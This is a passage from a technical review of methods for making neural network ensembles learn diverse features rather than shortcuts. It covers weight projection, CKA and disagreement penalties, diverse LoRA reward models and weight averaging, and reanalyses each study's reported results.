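In Waterbirds, about 95% of the training birds appear on the background that matches their type. Suppose the simple model detects the background perfectly and ignores the bird. Within each class, its predictions split 95 to 5, so they have an entropy of 0.29 bits. A final model that also uses only the background makes the same predictions, so the penalty is λ × 0.29. A final model that always identifies the bird correctly from its shape makes the same prediction for every photograph in a class, so the penalty is zero.

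If the match were 100%, the penalty would be zero for both final models, as it was for the two sky detectors in the previous section, unless their scores still varied with some detail of the background. The method therefore works best when the training data contain at least a few exceptions to the shortcut.

Training the small model first didn't work for Clark and colleagues, probably because their ensemble multiplies the two models' predictions, so the large model has little left to learn once the small one predicts most of the labels correctly. Vasudeva and colleagues avoid this problem because their final model has to classify every photograph by itself.

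Dagaev and colleagues (2021) give less weight to training examples that a weak model already classifies correctly. Suppose an example's weight is one minus the weak model's probability for the correct class. If the weak model is a sky detector, it might give "bird" a probability of 0.95 for a bird against blue sky and 0.05 for a sparrow on a pavement, so their weights are 0.05 and 0.95. With 95 sky birds and 5 pavement sparrows, each group has a total weight of 4.75, which makes a sky detector a poor solution.

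This approach needs exceptions even more than CMID does. If every training bird has sky behind it, all the weights are 0.05 and the training problem doesn't change. Yunis makes a similar objection to methods that give more weight to earlier models' mistakes. On the digit-and-photograph images, there are no such mistakes. Where a few do exist, a method that keeps only those examples may lead the next model to learn a new shortcut from the small sample. Projection can work without exceptions because it changes which features the next model can use, not which examples count.

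Another approach removes simple features inside a single network. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023), Tiwari and Shenoy attach a small auxiliary classifier to an early layer and train it to predict the label. Features the classifier can use this early in the network count as simple. They then freeze the classifier and train the early layers with a "forgetting" loss that makes it fail, while the rest of the network continues to learn the task. They report better accuracy on BAR than earlier debiasing work.

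A frozen auxiliary classifier tests only one way of extracting the feature. If it detects blueness from unit 1, the early layers can satisfy the forgetting loss by moving blueness to unit 2. Retraining the auxiliary classifier and repeating the erasure would fix this. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, a 2025 workshop paper, modifies the sieve and proposes a penalty on correlations between neurons.

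### One at a time or all together

Teney and colleagues also began by training models in sequence. They followed methods in which the first model is weak by design, for example because it sees only part of the input, and a second model must differ from it, but they measured the difference with input gradients. They then realized that simplicity bias makes any ordinary network a weak first model, so they gave all the models the same architecture and extended the sequence beyond two.

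They wrote a version that trains all the models in parallel only as a baseline, but it did better than the sequence, which they gave up after much effort to improve it. On the four-part collages, each new model in the sequence differed only slightly from the one before. It might use another pixel of the digit, but it never moved to a different part of the image, even after they had trained a very large number of models. The result was the same whether the penalty compared a new model with the previous one or with all earlier ones. They give no accuracy figures for the sequence, and they call their explanation intuitive.

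The geometry makes the explanation plausible. Each part of a collage has 64 pixels. An earlier model's gradient rules out one direction at each collage, so 63 directions remain within the digit alone, and using one of them is the easiest way for a new model to differ. Yunis's networks did use features outside the digit, perhaps because his rule is strict and applies to all images at once. The classification loss can outweigh a penalty, and a gradient constraint at one image still allows the model to use the forbidden direction at another.

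Another advantage of parallel training is that every model can still change. In the 2018 LIT experiments, ordinary networks blended two equally simple features. Sequential training would fix that blend as the first model, leaving the next model only the direction of the difference between the features, which doesn't predict the label. LIT could recover the planted rules because both of its models were still changing.

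Training in sequence also has advantages. Yunis does it partly because Jeffares and colleagues showed that joint training can collapse into poor solutions. The earlier models no longer change, so they can't adjust together with a new one to produce differences that cancel. Training in sequence also takes only enough memory to train one model at a time, and weight projection stores only three vectors per layer for each round. Nobody has to choose the number of models in advance. The drawback is time, since 50 rounds of 2,000 epochs add up to 100,000 epochs.

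### Lost features and when to stop

The features that later models use depend on the first model. If the first model uses only the sky, the loop blocks the sky and a later model may use shape. If it uses a blend of the two, the loop blocks the blend, and later models may be unable to use either feature cleanly. Shah and colleagues found that when several features are equally simple, different random starts lead to different ones, so running the whole loop from several starts could give different sets of features.

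The number of directions removed per round also matters. Yunis removes three from each layer. In Morwani and colleagues' experiments, one direction nearly determined the predictions on two-class Imagenette, so removing three would also block two that the network barely used. They needed ten directions on ten-class Imagenette, so removing three would leave most of the old solution available to the next network.

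Training in sequence can block the intended feature in this way before any model has learned it properly. If the intended feature is the simplest one, the first model learns it and the later models are merely worse. Teney and colleagues concede that parallel training doesn't guarantee a clean separation either. They claim only that, in a large enough set, no model can be split further into locally independent functions.

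Weight projection can run for only a limited number of rounds, because each round removes directions from a layer that has a fixed number of them. A hidden layer with 256 units that loses three directions per round runs out after 85 rounds. Yunis's 50 rounds remove 150 of the 256 directions.

A drop in accuracy is an unreliable signal for when to stop training new networks. In Yunis's experiment, training accuracy stayed near 100% throughout, so it could not show when to stop. Held-out accuracy fell as the networks moved from the digits to the photographs, so stopping at the first clear drop would have discarded the networks that the method was meant to find. The same drop could also mean that no useful feature is left and the network is memorizing its training images.

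A held-out set from the training distribution can't distinguish these cases, since in both the new model looks worse than the first. Researchers can avoid having to decide when to stop by keeping the model from every round and choosing among them with a few labelled images from the new setting, though some of the models they train will be useless.

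## Larger networks trained from scratch

On the digit-and-photograph images, retraining gives near-copies of the first network, so almost any working penalty looks good by comparison. But with larger networks trained on varied photographs, random restarts already learn different features, so a penalty is worth using only if it does better than restarts alone.

### Four small networks against one wide one

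Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, trained several ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then froze the networks, joined the features from their next-to-last layers into one list, and trained a linear classifier (a linear probe) on that list for each new task. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and on two of the new tasks, iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and CIFAR-100.

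| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.58 | 37.91 | 73.23 |
| One, twice as wide | 93.9 | 77.58 | 37.34 | 72.65 |
| One, four times as wide | 375 | 78.46 | 38.71 | 74.81 |
| Four joined and trained as one | 94 | 75.62 | 41.89 | 74.06 |
| Four trained separately | 94 | 78.15 | 46.55 | 78.19 |
| Ten trained separately | 235 | 78.36 | 49.65 | 79.61 |

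The four separate networks and the double-width network have almost the same number of parameters. On ImageNet they differ by about half a point, but on iNaturalist the four networks lead by 9 points. The number of features available to the probe can't explain this lead. The four networks provide 8,192 and the double-width network provides 4,096, but the network four times as wide also provides 8,192 and scores only 38.71%.

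When Zhang and Bottou trained the same four networks jointly as one, ImageNet accuracy stayed at the level of a single ResNet-50. The combined network relied almost entirely on one branch, and the accuracies of individual branches differed by as much as 73 percentage points. Jeffares and colleagues also found joint training worse than independent training, but in their case the cause was the members' offsets.

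Zhang and Bottou explain the gain by defining information relative to a task. One set of features contains information that another lacks if adding the first set to the second lowers the loss of the best linear classifier. If blueness already predicts every training label, shape adds no information, so training does not favor keeping it. Two networks that are equivalent on the training distribution can therefore differ greatly on other images, such as photographs of sparrows on pavements.

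Two of their experiments support this account. In the first, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and probed it on CIFAR-100. With slight weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, accuracy was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 29.2% on CIFAR-100. Without weight decay, it was 91.4% and 49.7%. In the second, they saved five snapshots during one training run with a large step size and joined their features. On tasks with only one or five examples per class, the snapshots did about as well as five separately trained networks, which suggests that a network learns useful features during training and later loses them.

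Joined networks also had an advantage with vision transformers and with self-supervised networks, which train on unlabelled images. Four self-supervised networks with 2.3 billion parameters in total reached 85.5% on ImageNet after separate fine-tuning. The largest single network of the same family, with 10 billion parameters, reached 85.8%.

A wide network also takes more computation per training step, so matching parameter counts is not the only fair comparison. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that deep networks learn sparse representations that keep only the features their training task requires. According to Yunis, they matched the networks for computation, and the larger one still did worse on new data.

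These results don't contradict those of Shah and colleagues. When one feature is much simpler than the rest, the network relies on it in every training run. ImageNet probably has many features of similar usefulness, and networks trained from different seeds learn different combinations of them.

Zhang and Bottou found that deliberate diversity can still help in tumor detection on Camelyon17. They compared several ways of building a starting set of features before the final training. One was Bonsai, an earlier method by Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, which trains networks on reweighted data so that they find different features, then trains one network to reproduce all their outputs. Bonsai with two rounds of feature discovery led to 78.2% accuracy at the test hospital, compared with 66.9% for one network trained to reproduce two random restarts and 76.5% for the joined features of 20 restarts.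 The spread between runs was 2.6 points for Bonsai and 4.8 for the pair of restarts, so Bonsai's lead is clear over the pair but not over the 20 restarts.

### Penalties on a small version of ImageNet

Yunis tested whether weight projection and a CKA penalty could beat random restarts in a similar design. He trained ResNet-18s on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, using only 10 of the 1,000 classes (roughly 13,000 images) to save time. Each ensemble had ten members, each trained for 50 epochs. For comparison, he trained one network four times as wide, with 181 million parameters against about 110 million for the whole ensemble. He then used a linear probe on CIFAR-100 to measure how useful the features were. The table gives averages over five seeds.

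| Training method | Probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One wide network | 25.1 ± 0.6 |
| Random restarts | 29.8 ± 0.4 |
| Weight projection | 30.4 ± 0.3 |
| CKA penalty | 35.7 ± 0.3 |

Weight projection works as it did on the digit-and-photograph images, except that each round blocks the strongest directions that make up 5% of a layer's singular values, instead of a fixed three, because layers in a ResNet-18 vary greatly in size.

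The CKA penalty acts on representations, whose similarity CKA measures from 0 to 1. Yunis trained the members in sequence. For each batch, he picked one earlier member at random, because comparing the new member with all earlier ones at once would have taken too much memory or disk space. He ran the same images through both networks and added their average linear CKA over a chosen set of layers, multiplied by a strength γ, to the loss. The best version applied the penalty to the second convolution in each block with γ = 10.

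The penalty's gain of 5.9 points over restarts is larger than the restarts' gain over the wide network. Both ensembles give the probe the same number of features, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Yunis reports the best setting from a search over layers and values of γ from 0.1 to 1,000, which favors the penalty. But the gain is many times the variation between seeds, so the search alone is unlikely to explain it.

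How far the result extends is much less certain. All the accuracies are low compared with the 73% that a single ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet reaches on CIFAR-100 in Zhang and Bottou's experiments. Telling ten classes apart takes few features, so ordinary training leaves many unlearned and a penalty has plenty of room to help. With all 1,000 classes, each network has to learn many more features anyway, so the gain could be much smaller. The probe measures whether the features are useful for a related task, not whether any member avoids a particular shortcut.

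### Why projection found the same features again

Projection beat restarts by only 0.6 points, about the size of the error margins. Yunis thinks the later networks relearned the same features in permuted form. Suppose hidden unit 1 detects blue sky in the first network, and the next layer reads it through the pattern (1, 0). Projection blocks that pattern, but the second network can detect sky with unit 2 and read it through (0, 1), which projection allows, and produce the same output.

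To check this, Yunis measured linear CKA between the members of each ensemble. Reordering the units of a layer doesn't change CKA, so members with permuted copies of the same features would still get a high score. The values for projection were close to those for random restarts, so he concludes that projection made the members no more diverse than restarting did.

That measurement is consistent with the permutation explanation, but the CKA would be the same if members had learned partly different features, to the same extent as restarts do. Matching the units of two members and checking whether they respond to the same images would better distinguish the two explanations. The projected networks also all began from the same initial weights, whereas the restarts began from different ones, so projection may have added about as much variety as a new initialization would have.

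### Language models trained on simple stories

Yunis notes that earlier work on learning diverse features ignored language modeling, where the task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). He trained small eight-layer transformers with 512 hidden units on BabiStories, a dataset of simple stories, and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The two datasets share much of their vocabulary but cover different topics. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities predicted by its six members.

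One can measure the cross-entropy of the predictions on Wikipedia directly, without a probe; lower is better. Yunis reports that random restarts beat a single network three times as wide on Wikipedia but did slightly worse on the stories. He gives no Wikipedia figure for the wide network, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

| Training method | Cross-entropy on Simple English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
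| Random restarts | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| CKA penalty | 7.69 ± 0.03 |
| CKA, most similar layers only | 7.71 ± 0.02 |
| CKA, tokens pooled within each passage | 7.72 ± 0.03 |
| CKA, individual tokens compared | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| CKA, after random projection | 7.71 ± 0.05 |
| NCL, Jensen-Shannon divergence | 7.69 ± 0.02 |
| NCL, squared difference | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| NCL, correct token only | 7.66 ± 0.02 |
| More weight on an earlier member's errors | 7.66 ± 0.01 |
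| More weight on its largest errors only | 7.65 ± 0.02 |
| More weight where it was uncertain | 7.65 ± 0.03 |
| More weight where it was most uncertain only | 7.65 ± 0.02 |

Each variant of the CKA penalty addresses a possible reason it failed. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total, so a network might satisfy the penalty by moving a feature to a different layer. Yunis therefore tried penalizing only the most similar pair of layers.

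Another worry was that each batch had too few examples. The basic penalty treats a whole passage as one vector, which has 196,608 entries for 256 tokens with 768 numbers each, and a batch contains only 64 passages. (These sizes come from his discussion of the problem. His appendix lists shorter passages and 512 hidden units.) With so few examples, even two sets of random noise would have a linear CKA close to 1. Comparing individual tokens gives 16,384 examples per batch and lowers the expected value for noise to about 0.04. The token-level penalty still did no better than restarts, so the shortage of examples can't be the whole problem.

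### Different representations, similar gradients

Yunis also computed CKA between two members' gradients of the prediction loss at each layer, which show how the layer's output would have to change to improve the prediction. On images, the CKA penalty lowered the similarity of both the representations and the gradients. On text, it lowered the similarity of the representations but left the gradients as similar as those of restarts. He concludes that the language models satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions much.

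This is possible because a layer can hold a lot of variation that later layers ignore, like the private unit in the earlier example, where two sky detectors had a CKA of 0.01. Yunis suggests that image classifiers with few classes have spare capacity to arrange their representations differently, while language models need most of their capacity for a task on which they can't reach zero error.

The gradients are indirect evidence, however, because language models with different predictions can have similar gradients. Suppose two models each give the correct next token a probability of 0.1 and spread the rest evenly over nine wrong tokens, with no wrong token in common. The gradient of the loss with respect to a model's output scores is its predicted probabilities minus 1 at the correct token. Both gradients are −0.9 at the correct token and 0.1 at nine others, so the cosine between them is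 0.81/0.90, or 0.9. Because the correct token is the same for every model, gradient similarity on text stays high even when the models favor different wrong tokens. Comparing the members' predicted probabilities on Wikipedia would show more directly whether their behavior had changed.

### Penalties on outputs and extra weight on mistakes

Yunis next tried penalties on the predictions themselves. His version of NCL trains members in sequence to avoid learner collusion, in which jointly trained members add offsets that cancel in the average. It averages the new member's prediction with one earlier member's, then subtracts from the loss a multiple of the difference between the new member's prediction and that average. Because distributions over about 50,000 tokens can differ in many ways that aren't useful, he also tried a version that compares only the probability of the correct token.

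The remaining methods change how much each token counts in the loss. If an earlier member gave the correct token a probability *p*, the new member's loss at that token gets a weight proportional to 1 + γ(1 − *p*). With γ = 1, a token that the earlier member predicted with probability 0.9 gets a relative weight of 1.1, and one that it predicted with probability 0.1 gets 1.9. Every token still contributes to the loss, unlike in methods that keep only the mistakes. A variant uses the earlier member's uncertainty, measured by entropy, in place of its error.

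These methods have the lowest losses in the table, but the improvement is at most 0.03, so the ensemble gives the correct token about 3% more probability on average. Part of that probably comes from reporting the best of many settings. The version that weights only the largest errors had six thresholds and a range of γ from 0.01 to 10, which makes 24 combinations if γ was tried at one value per factor of ten. If the ±0.02 is a standard deviation over five runs, picking the best of 24 equally good settings would produce an apparent gain of nearly 0.02. For the CKA penalty, the same search makes the negative result more convincing, since even the best setting did no better than restarts.

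Yunis suggests that difficult tokens already dominate the cross-entropy, so giving them more weight leads to a similar solution. He also tried weighting the members unequally at each token, based on either the entropy of each member's prediction or its distance from the ensemble's prediction, which gave losses of 7.69 and 7.67, respectively. This comparison is hard to interpret because he lists 7.68 for the evenly weighted average of runs that scored 7.65 in the earlier test.

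The test may be too hard to separate these methods. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 7.68 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 2,200 for the correct token. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, and a model that used only token frequencies might come close to 7.68. Models that predict the text this poorly may gain from an ensemble mainly because averaging softens confident mistakes, which depends little on which features the members learned. A test on text closer to the stories, or larger models trained on more varied text, could give a different result.

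### Input gradients at this scale

Neither Zhang and Bottou nor Yunis tried a penalty on input gradients. Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, tested a related penalty on ensembles of five ResNet-50 networks and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The penalty uses Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map of the image regions that support a prediction. For each channel of a late layer, Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the correct class's score over all positions. It then sums the channels, weighted by these averages, and sets negative values to zero. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between the members' maps, so it pushes the members to use different image regions, whereas the feature penalty of Teney and colleagues pushed classifiers to use different patterns.

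On ImageNet, the penalty hardly changed the ensemble's accuracy (75.20%, compared with 75.16% for independent training) or the correlation between its members' predictions (93.8%, compared with 93.7%). Independently trained members had a correlation of only about 63% on CIFAR-100, so the ImageNet members were unusually alike. The low initial learning rate (0.001, compared with 0.1 for the smaller networks) is consistent with the members having been fine-tuned from one pretrained network. If they were, the experiment is weak evidence about training from scratch.

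The penalty did help the ensemble recognize unfamiliar images. The AUC for distinguishing ImageNet photographs from very different ones rose from 82.7 to 86.0. Part of the gain may come from a new score that Dereka and colleagues propose for detecting such images, based on the members' average class scores. Two of the prediction penalties did badly at this scale. ADP raised the average member's error from 25.4% to 34.6% without improving the ensemble, and DICE failed to converge.

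*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) uses CKA to compare penalties on ImageNet. Penalizing similarity between two members' attribution maps, which mark the pixels behind a prediction, made their layers less alike than an NCL penalty or independent training of different architectures did. Yunis's results with language models suggest that low CKA doesn't guarantee different behavior.

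An input-gradient penalty on a language model would face a more basic problem, because the input is a sequence of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and the penalty could use gradients with respect to that vector. But each member learns its own embeddings. Suppose one member stores "sky" as (1, 0) and "wing" as (0, 1), while another stores them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If both respond only to "sky", their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so LIT's penalty is zero even though both members use the same feature.

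Taking the dot product of the gradient with every token's embedding removes this ambiguity. Both members then get 1 for "sky" and 0 for "wing", and the squared cosine similarity is 1, as it should be. The resulting list has one entry per vocabulary token at every position, or about 6.4 million for a passage of 128 tokens. Giving all members the same frozen embeddings would make their gradients comparable without this step.

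Trinh and colleagues point out that computing the gradient of every class score takes one backward pass per class, which for a language model means about 50,000 passes. They compare only the gradient of the correct class's score, and a penalty for language models could likewise use only the correct next token's score. Even then, the gradient describes only how the score responds to tiny changes in an embedding. Replacing a word swaps its embedding for a different token's vector, so members with orthogonal gradients could still respond to the replacement in the same way.

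## Diversity penalties on pretrained models

People often take a network already trained on a large general dataset and continue training it on their own task, which is called fine-tuning. A network pretrained on millions of varied photographs probably already responds to both blue sky and bird shapes. A penalty then only has to make some member use the shape features the network already detects, which is why Teney and colleagues could train their classifiers on a shared frozen extractor.

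The members of a fine-tuned ensemble also start close together, and changing the random seed doesn't move them far apart. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) retrained the last two layers of a pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet five times with different seeds. The five networks gave an average of only 1.05 different answers per ordinary test photograph and 1.09 per lightly corrupted one, out of a possible 5.

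### Disagreeing on hard training photographs

Lee and colleagues and Pagliardini and colleagues reward disagreement on unlabelled images that show the features in new combinations, but there is no obvious set of such images for ImageNet. The method of Rubinstein and colleagues, Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), instead uses the training photographs that the ensemble classifies badly. Each member minimizes its usual cross-entropy plus λα times Pagliardini and colleagues' penalty on agreement between two members. The weight α is different for each photograph:

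α = (ensemble's loss on the photograph) / (average loss in the batch)²

If the average loss is 0.5 late in training, a photograph with a loss of 2 has a weight of 8, and one with a loss of 0.05 has a weight of 0.2. Early in training, when the average loss might be 5, even a photograph with a loss of 5 has a weight of only 0.2. The penalty therefore stays weak until the ensemble's mistakes are a useful sign of which photographs are hard.

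Like NCL, SED conflicts with the labels, but the weights limit most of this conflict to photographs that the ensemble already gets wrong.

To save time, SED compares one random pair of members per batch instead of all pairs. The table shows the accuracy of the averaged predictions on ImageNet, on ImageNet-A (photographs that standard networks misclassify) and on ImageNet-R (drawings, cartoons and other renditions). All the networks are transformers, and only their last two layers are trained.

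| Ensemble size | Members compared per batch | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | | 85.4 | 37.9 | 44.7 | |
| 5 | 2 | 85.3 | 42.4 | 48.1 | 53 |
| 5 | 3 | 85.2 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 388 |
| 5 | 5 | 85.1 | 37.6 | 44.9 | 585 |
| 50 | 2 | 83.7 | 50.1 | 54.0 | 2,189 |
| 50 | 10 | 83.4 | 48.5 | 53.0 | 7,244 |

With one pair per batch, SED gained 3 to 5 points over a single network on the unusual images with five members, and 9 to 12 points with 50. Rubinstein and colleagues report that SED's averaged predictions also beat random-restart ensembles on these images, including ensembles whose members had different hyperparameters. SED's best single member was no better than the best member of those ensembles.

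The disagreement penalty probably does not cause this gain. Comparing all five members in every batch applies the penalty to ten pairs instead of one, yet accuracy fell back to the level of a single network. Rubinstein and colleagues mention that the random sampling sometimes makes members diverse even without the penalty. That would make sense if only the sampled pair trains on each batch's classification loss, since each member would then train on a different subset of the photographs. In an ensemble of 50, each member would train on only 4% of the batches, which adds up to less than half an epoch over ten epochs. Training with the sampling but without the penalty would test this explanation, but their accuracy tables include no such run.

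Two other experiments support the same conclusion. The first replaced the changing weights with a fixed list of 18,002 photographs on which the pretrained network was unsure. Accuracy was the same on ImageNet-A (42.4%) and slightly higher on ImageNet-R (48.5%), so it matters little which photographs the members disagree on. The second trained only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-18. SED scored 69.6% on ImageNet and 20.8% on ImageNet-R, compared with 69.8% and 20.8% for a random-restart ensemble.

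The results on Waterbirds are better evidence for the penalty itself, because all four members were compared in every batch. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, averaged predictions were 80.6% accurate with SED and 72.0% with ordinary training. The best single member scored 83.5% with SED and 76.5% with ordinary training. Like CMID, SED depends on exceptions, in this case the few training birds on the "wrong" background, which a background detector misclassifies. If one member uses the background and another uses the bird's shape, they disagree on exactly these photographs, so the penalty is low.

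Strong penalties produce disagreement that is useless for classification. In the most diverse ensemble, the five members gave five different answers to nearly every photograph, including ordinary ones, and the ensemble's accuracy on ImageNet was 1.0%. It was still the best at telling lightly corrupted photographs from clean ones, with an AUC of 0.681 compared with 0.619 for random restarts. The detection score is the sum, over all classes, of the highest probability that any member gives to each class. It is 1 if all members are certain of the same class and 5 if each is certain of a different one. An ensemble with a weaker penalty kept 82.9% accuracy and detected photographs of unfamiliar plants with an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.958 for random restarts and 0.969 for restarts with varied hyperparameters.

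### Attention heads inside one network

A penalty can also act on parts of a single network. A vision transformer takes in an image as a sequence of tokens, one for each small patch. Each layer has several attention heads, which each output a weighted mixture of the tokens, and the layer joins these outputs. *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization* (Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023) treats these heads like ensemble members.

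For each training image, the method backpropagates the top class's score to the layer's input tokens through one head at a time, which gives each head its own gradient for every token. The penalty is the squared cosine similarity between two heads' gradients for the same token, summed over pairs of heads and averaged over tokens. This is LIT's penalty, but it needs only one network and one backward pass per head. All the heads read the same tokens, so their gradients are directly comparable, unlike those of language models with separate embeddings.

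They tested the penalty on Waterbirds, both using all the heads and using only the head that did best on labelled OOD validation images.

| Training | Heads used at test time | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | 83.4 ± 0.4 |
| With penalty | All | 83.9 ± 0.8 |
| Ordinary | Best one | 85.7 ± 1.6 |
| With penalty | Best one | 88.0 ± 0.1 |

The penalty alone made no clear difference. Choosing one head from an ordinary network gained about 2 points, so some of its heads already relied less on the background than others did. The penalty widened these differences, and choosing a head then gained 4 points. In the digit-and-photograph data, the digit matched the vehicle in 90% of training images. Ordinary training reached 56.9% accuracy on images that broke this link. The penalty and the choice of a head each raised accuracy to between 62% and 65%, and using both raised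 it to 70.1%. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that most heads trained with the penalty could predict either the digit or the vehicle but not both.

These gains depend on labelled images from the shifted distribution, which the paper used to choose both the head and the hyperparameters. The paper compared the penalty only with ordinary training of one network, so the results don't show whether it beats several random restarts. The paper doesn't specify whether the transformers were pretrained, but the Waterbirds networks probably were, since they reached 96.5% accuracy on ordinary test images after training on only 4,795 photographs.

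### Pushing adapters apart

Fine-tuning several copies of a large language model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this by freezing the pretrained weights and adding a small trainable product, *BA*, to some of the weight matrices. For a *d* × *d* weight matrix, *A* is *r* × *d* and *B* is *d* × *r*, where *r* is much smaller than *d*. The rows of *A* are the patterns that the adapter detects in the layer's input, and *B* determines how they change the output. Training starts with random values in *A* and zeros in *B*, so at first the adapters change nothing and all members of a LoRA ensemble compute the same function.

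Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, use diverse LoRA ensembles as reward models. A reward model learns to score answers from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Developers then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. After a certain point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimization. The scores of unfamiliar answers may be wrong. If the members of a diverse ensemble disagree about such answers, training can lower the reward wherever their scores differ.

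To keep five adapters different, they stack the members' *A* matrices into one tall matrix and add a term to the training objective that rewards a high value of

(sum of the singular values) / √(sum of the squared singular values)

Suppose two members have one row each. If both rows are (1, 0), the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the singular values are 1 and 1, and the ratio is about 1.41. Because of the denominator, the ratio does not rise just because the members' weights get larger.

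The members of a LoRA ensemble share frozen weights, so a given pattern in a layer's input represents roughly the same thing in each member. This avoids a problem Yunis suspected in his weight projections, where a new network could relearn an old feature in different hidden units.

But the ratio may be nearly at its maximum before training starts. With five members, *r* = 8 and *d* = 4,096 (the width of Llama2-7B, one of the models used), the stack has 40 random rows in a space of 4,096 dimensions. These rows are almost orthogonal, so the ratio is about 99.9% of its maximum. The penalty then has an effect only if training pulls the adapters towards the same patterns. It also ignores *B*, so members can all rely on the same few patterns and keep the ratio high with other rows that barely affect the output.

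The table shows how often the reward models scored the preferred answer higher. The smaller model, from the OPT family, scored summaries of forum posts, and Llama2-7B scored a digital assistant's replies.

| Reward model | OPT | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One fully fine-tuned model | 69.4 | 68.5 |
| Five adapters, no penalty | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Five adapters with penalty | 69.7 | 72.0 |

The penalty gained one point over a plain LoRA ensemble on one model and nothing on the other. Zhai and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary between runs, so the one-point gain could be noise.

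The penalty made a clearer difference to the ensemble's uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation of the members' scores. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the uncertainty of the ensemble trained without the penalty rose quickly and then no longer separated good answers from overoptimized ones. With the penalty, uncertainty rose gradually throughout.

Subtracting the uncertainty from the reward then prevented overoptimization in the summarization task, but training on the diverse ensemble's average score did not. The complete method also beat standard training on both tasks when scored by a separate, stronger reward model. But standard training used a single fully fine-tuned reward model, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the diversity penalty and how much from using an ensemble and subtracting its uncertainty. Yunis's penalties,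 which he tested on language models trained from scratch, gave little or no gain over random restarts.

### Averaging the weights of separate runs

Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model can also be combined by averaging their weights instead of their predictions. This produces one network, which takes no more computation to run than a single member.

Averaging the members' weights works only if the weights are close together. Suppose a model multiplies its input by *w*². Two members with *w* = 1 and *w* = 1.1 multiply it by 1 and 1.21, for an average of 1.105. A model with the average weight, 1.05, multiplies it by almost the same amount, 1.1025. But members with *w* = 1 and *w* = −1 compute the same function, and their average weight is 0, so the averaged model always outputs zero. Networks trained from different random starts often have this kind of problem. Runs that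 start from the same pretrained weights usually stay close enough to average.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse the error of a weight-averaged network using Ueda and Nakano's decomposition into bias, variance and covariance, plus a term that grows with the squared distance between the weights. Their method, DiWA, reduces the covariance without a penalty. It fine-tunes many copies of one pretrained network with different learning rates, weight decay, dropout, image augmentations and batch orders, all within mild ranges so that the weights can still be averaged. It then averages either all the copies or only those that improve validation accuracy when added one by one, starting with the best. They report that DiWA improved on the best earlier results on every real-world dataset in DomainBed, a standard collection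 of tests on images from domains not seen in training.

Their analysis also shows that averaging can't help when a shortcut stops predicting the label. The error is then mostly bias, which averaging leaves unchanged, as it does for random restarts. For example, averaging failed on colored digits when the link between color and label was reversed in the test images. Averaging does reduce variance, which grows when test images look unlike the training images.

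A diversity penalty can work against weight averaging, since it pushes members apart and averaging requires them to be close. In the SED experiments, averaging the predictions of five members gave 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet-R, and averaging their weights gave 46.1%. With 50 members, prediction averaging gave 53.8% and weight averaging 46.5%. Weight averaging still beat a single network but gained only 0.4 points from the 45 extra members.

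### Why a mixture of shortcuts can help

Diversity can raise accuracy even if no member gives up its shortcuts. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with camels, cows and dogs. In the training photographs, camels are brown and stand on sand, cows have patches and stand on grass, and dogs are black and stand on a floor. One model uses shape and background, and another uses shape and fur. For a brown dog on grass, the first model gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so it predicts "cow". The second gives scores of 0.4, 0 and 0.6, so it predicts "camel". Averaging the scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the ensemble predicts "dog". This works because shape raises the dog score in both models, while background and fur raise the scores of different wrong classes.

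They work this out for two models that each use two reliable features and three shortcuts, with no overlap between the models. On new data, each shortcut stops tracking the label with probability *p* and then indicates one of the three classes at random. At *p* = 0.9, their formulas give accuracies of 91.9% for each model and 97.3% for the average of the two models' outputs. The single-model figure appears to be too high. Counting each tie between two classes as half an error reproduces their ensemble formula exactly but gives 86.5% for the single model, so the gain from averaging would be larger than they claim.

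To test this, Lin and colleagues built digit images with 32 colored patches, each a shortcut. Two networks with different random starts were 71.1% and 71.8% accurate at *p* = 0.7, and averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 78.6%. When the images had only one shortcut, both networks learned it and averaging hardly helped, which agrees with Ramé and colleagues' negative result on colored digits. An ensemble can dilute many weak shortcuts, but every member still learns a single dominant one, like the digit in the digit-and-photograph images.

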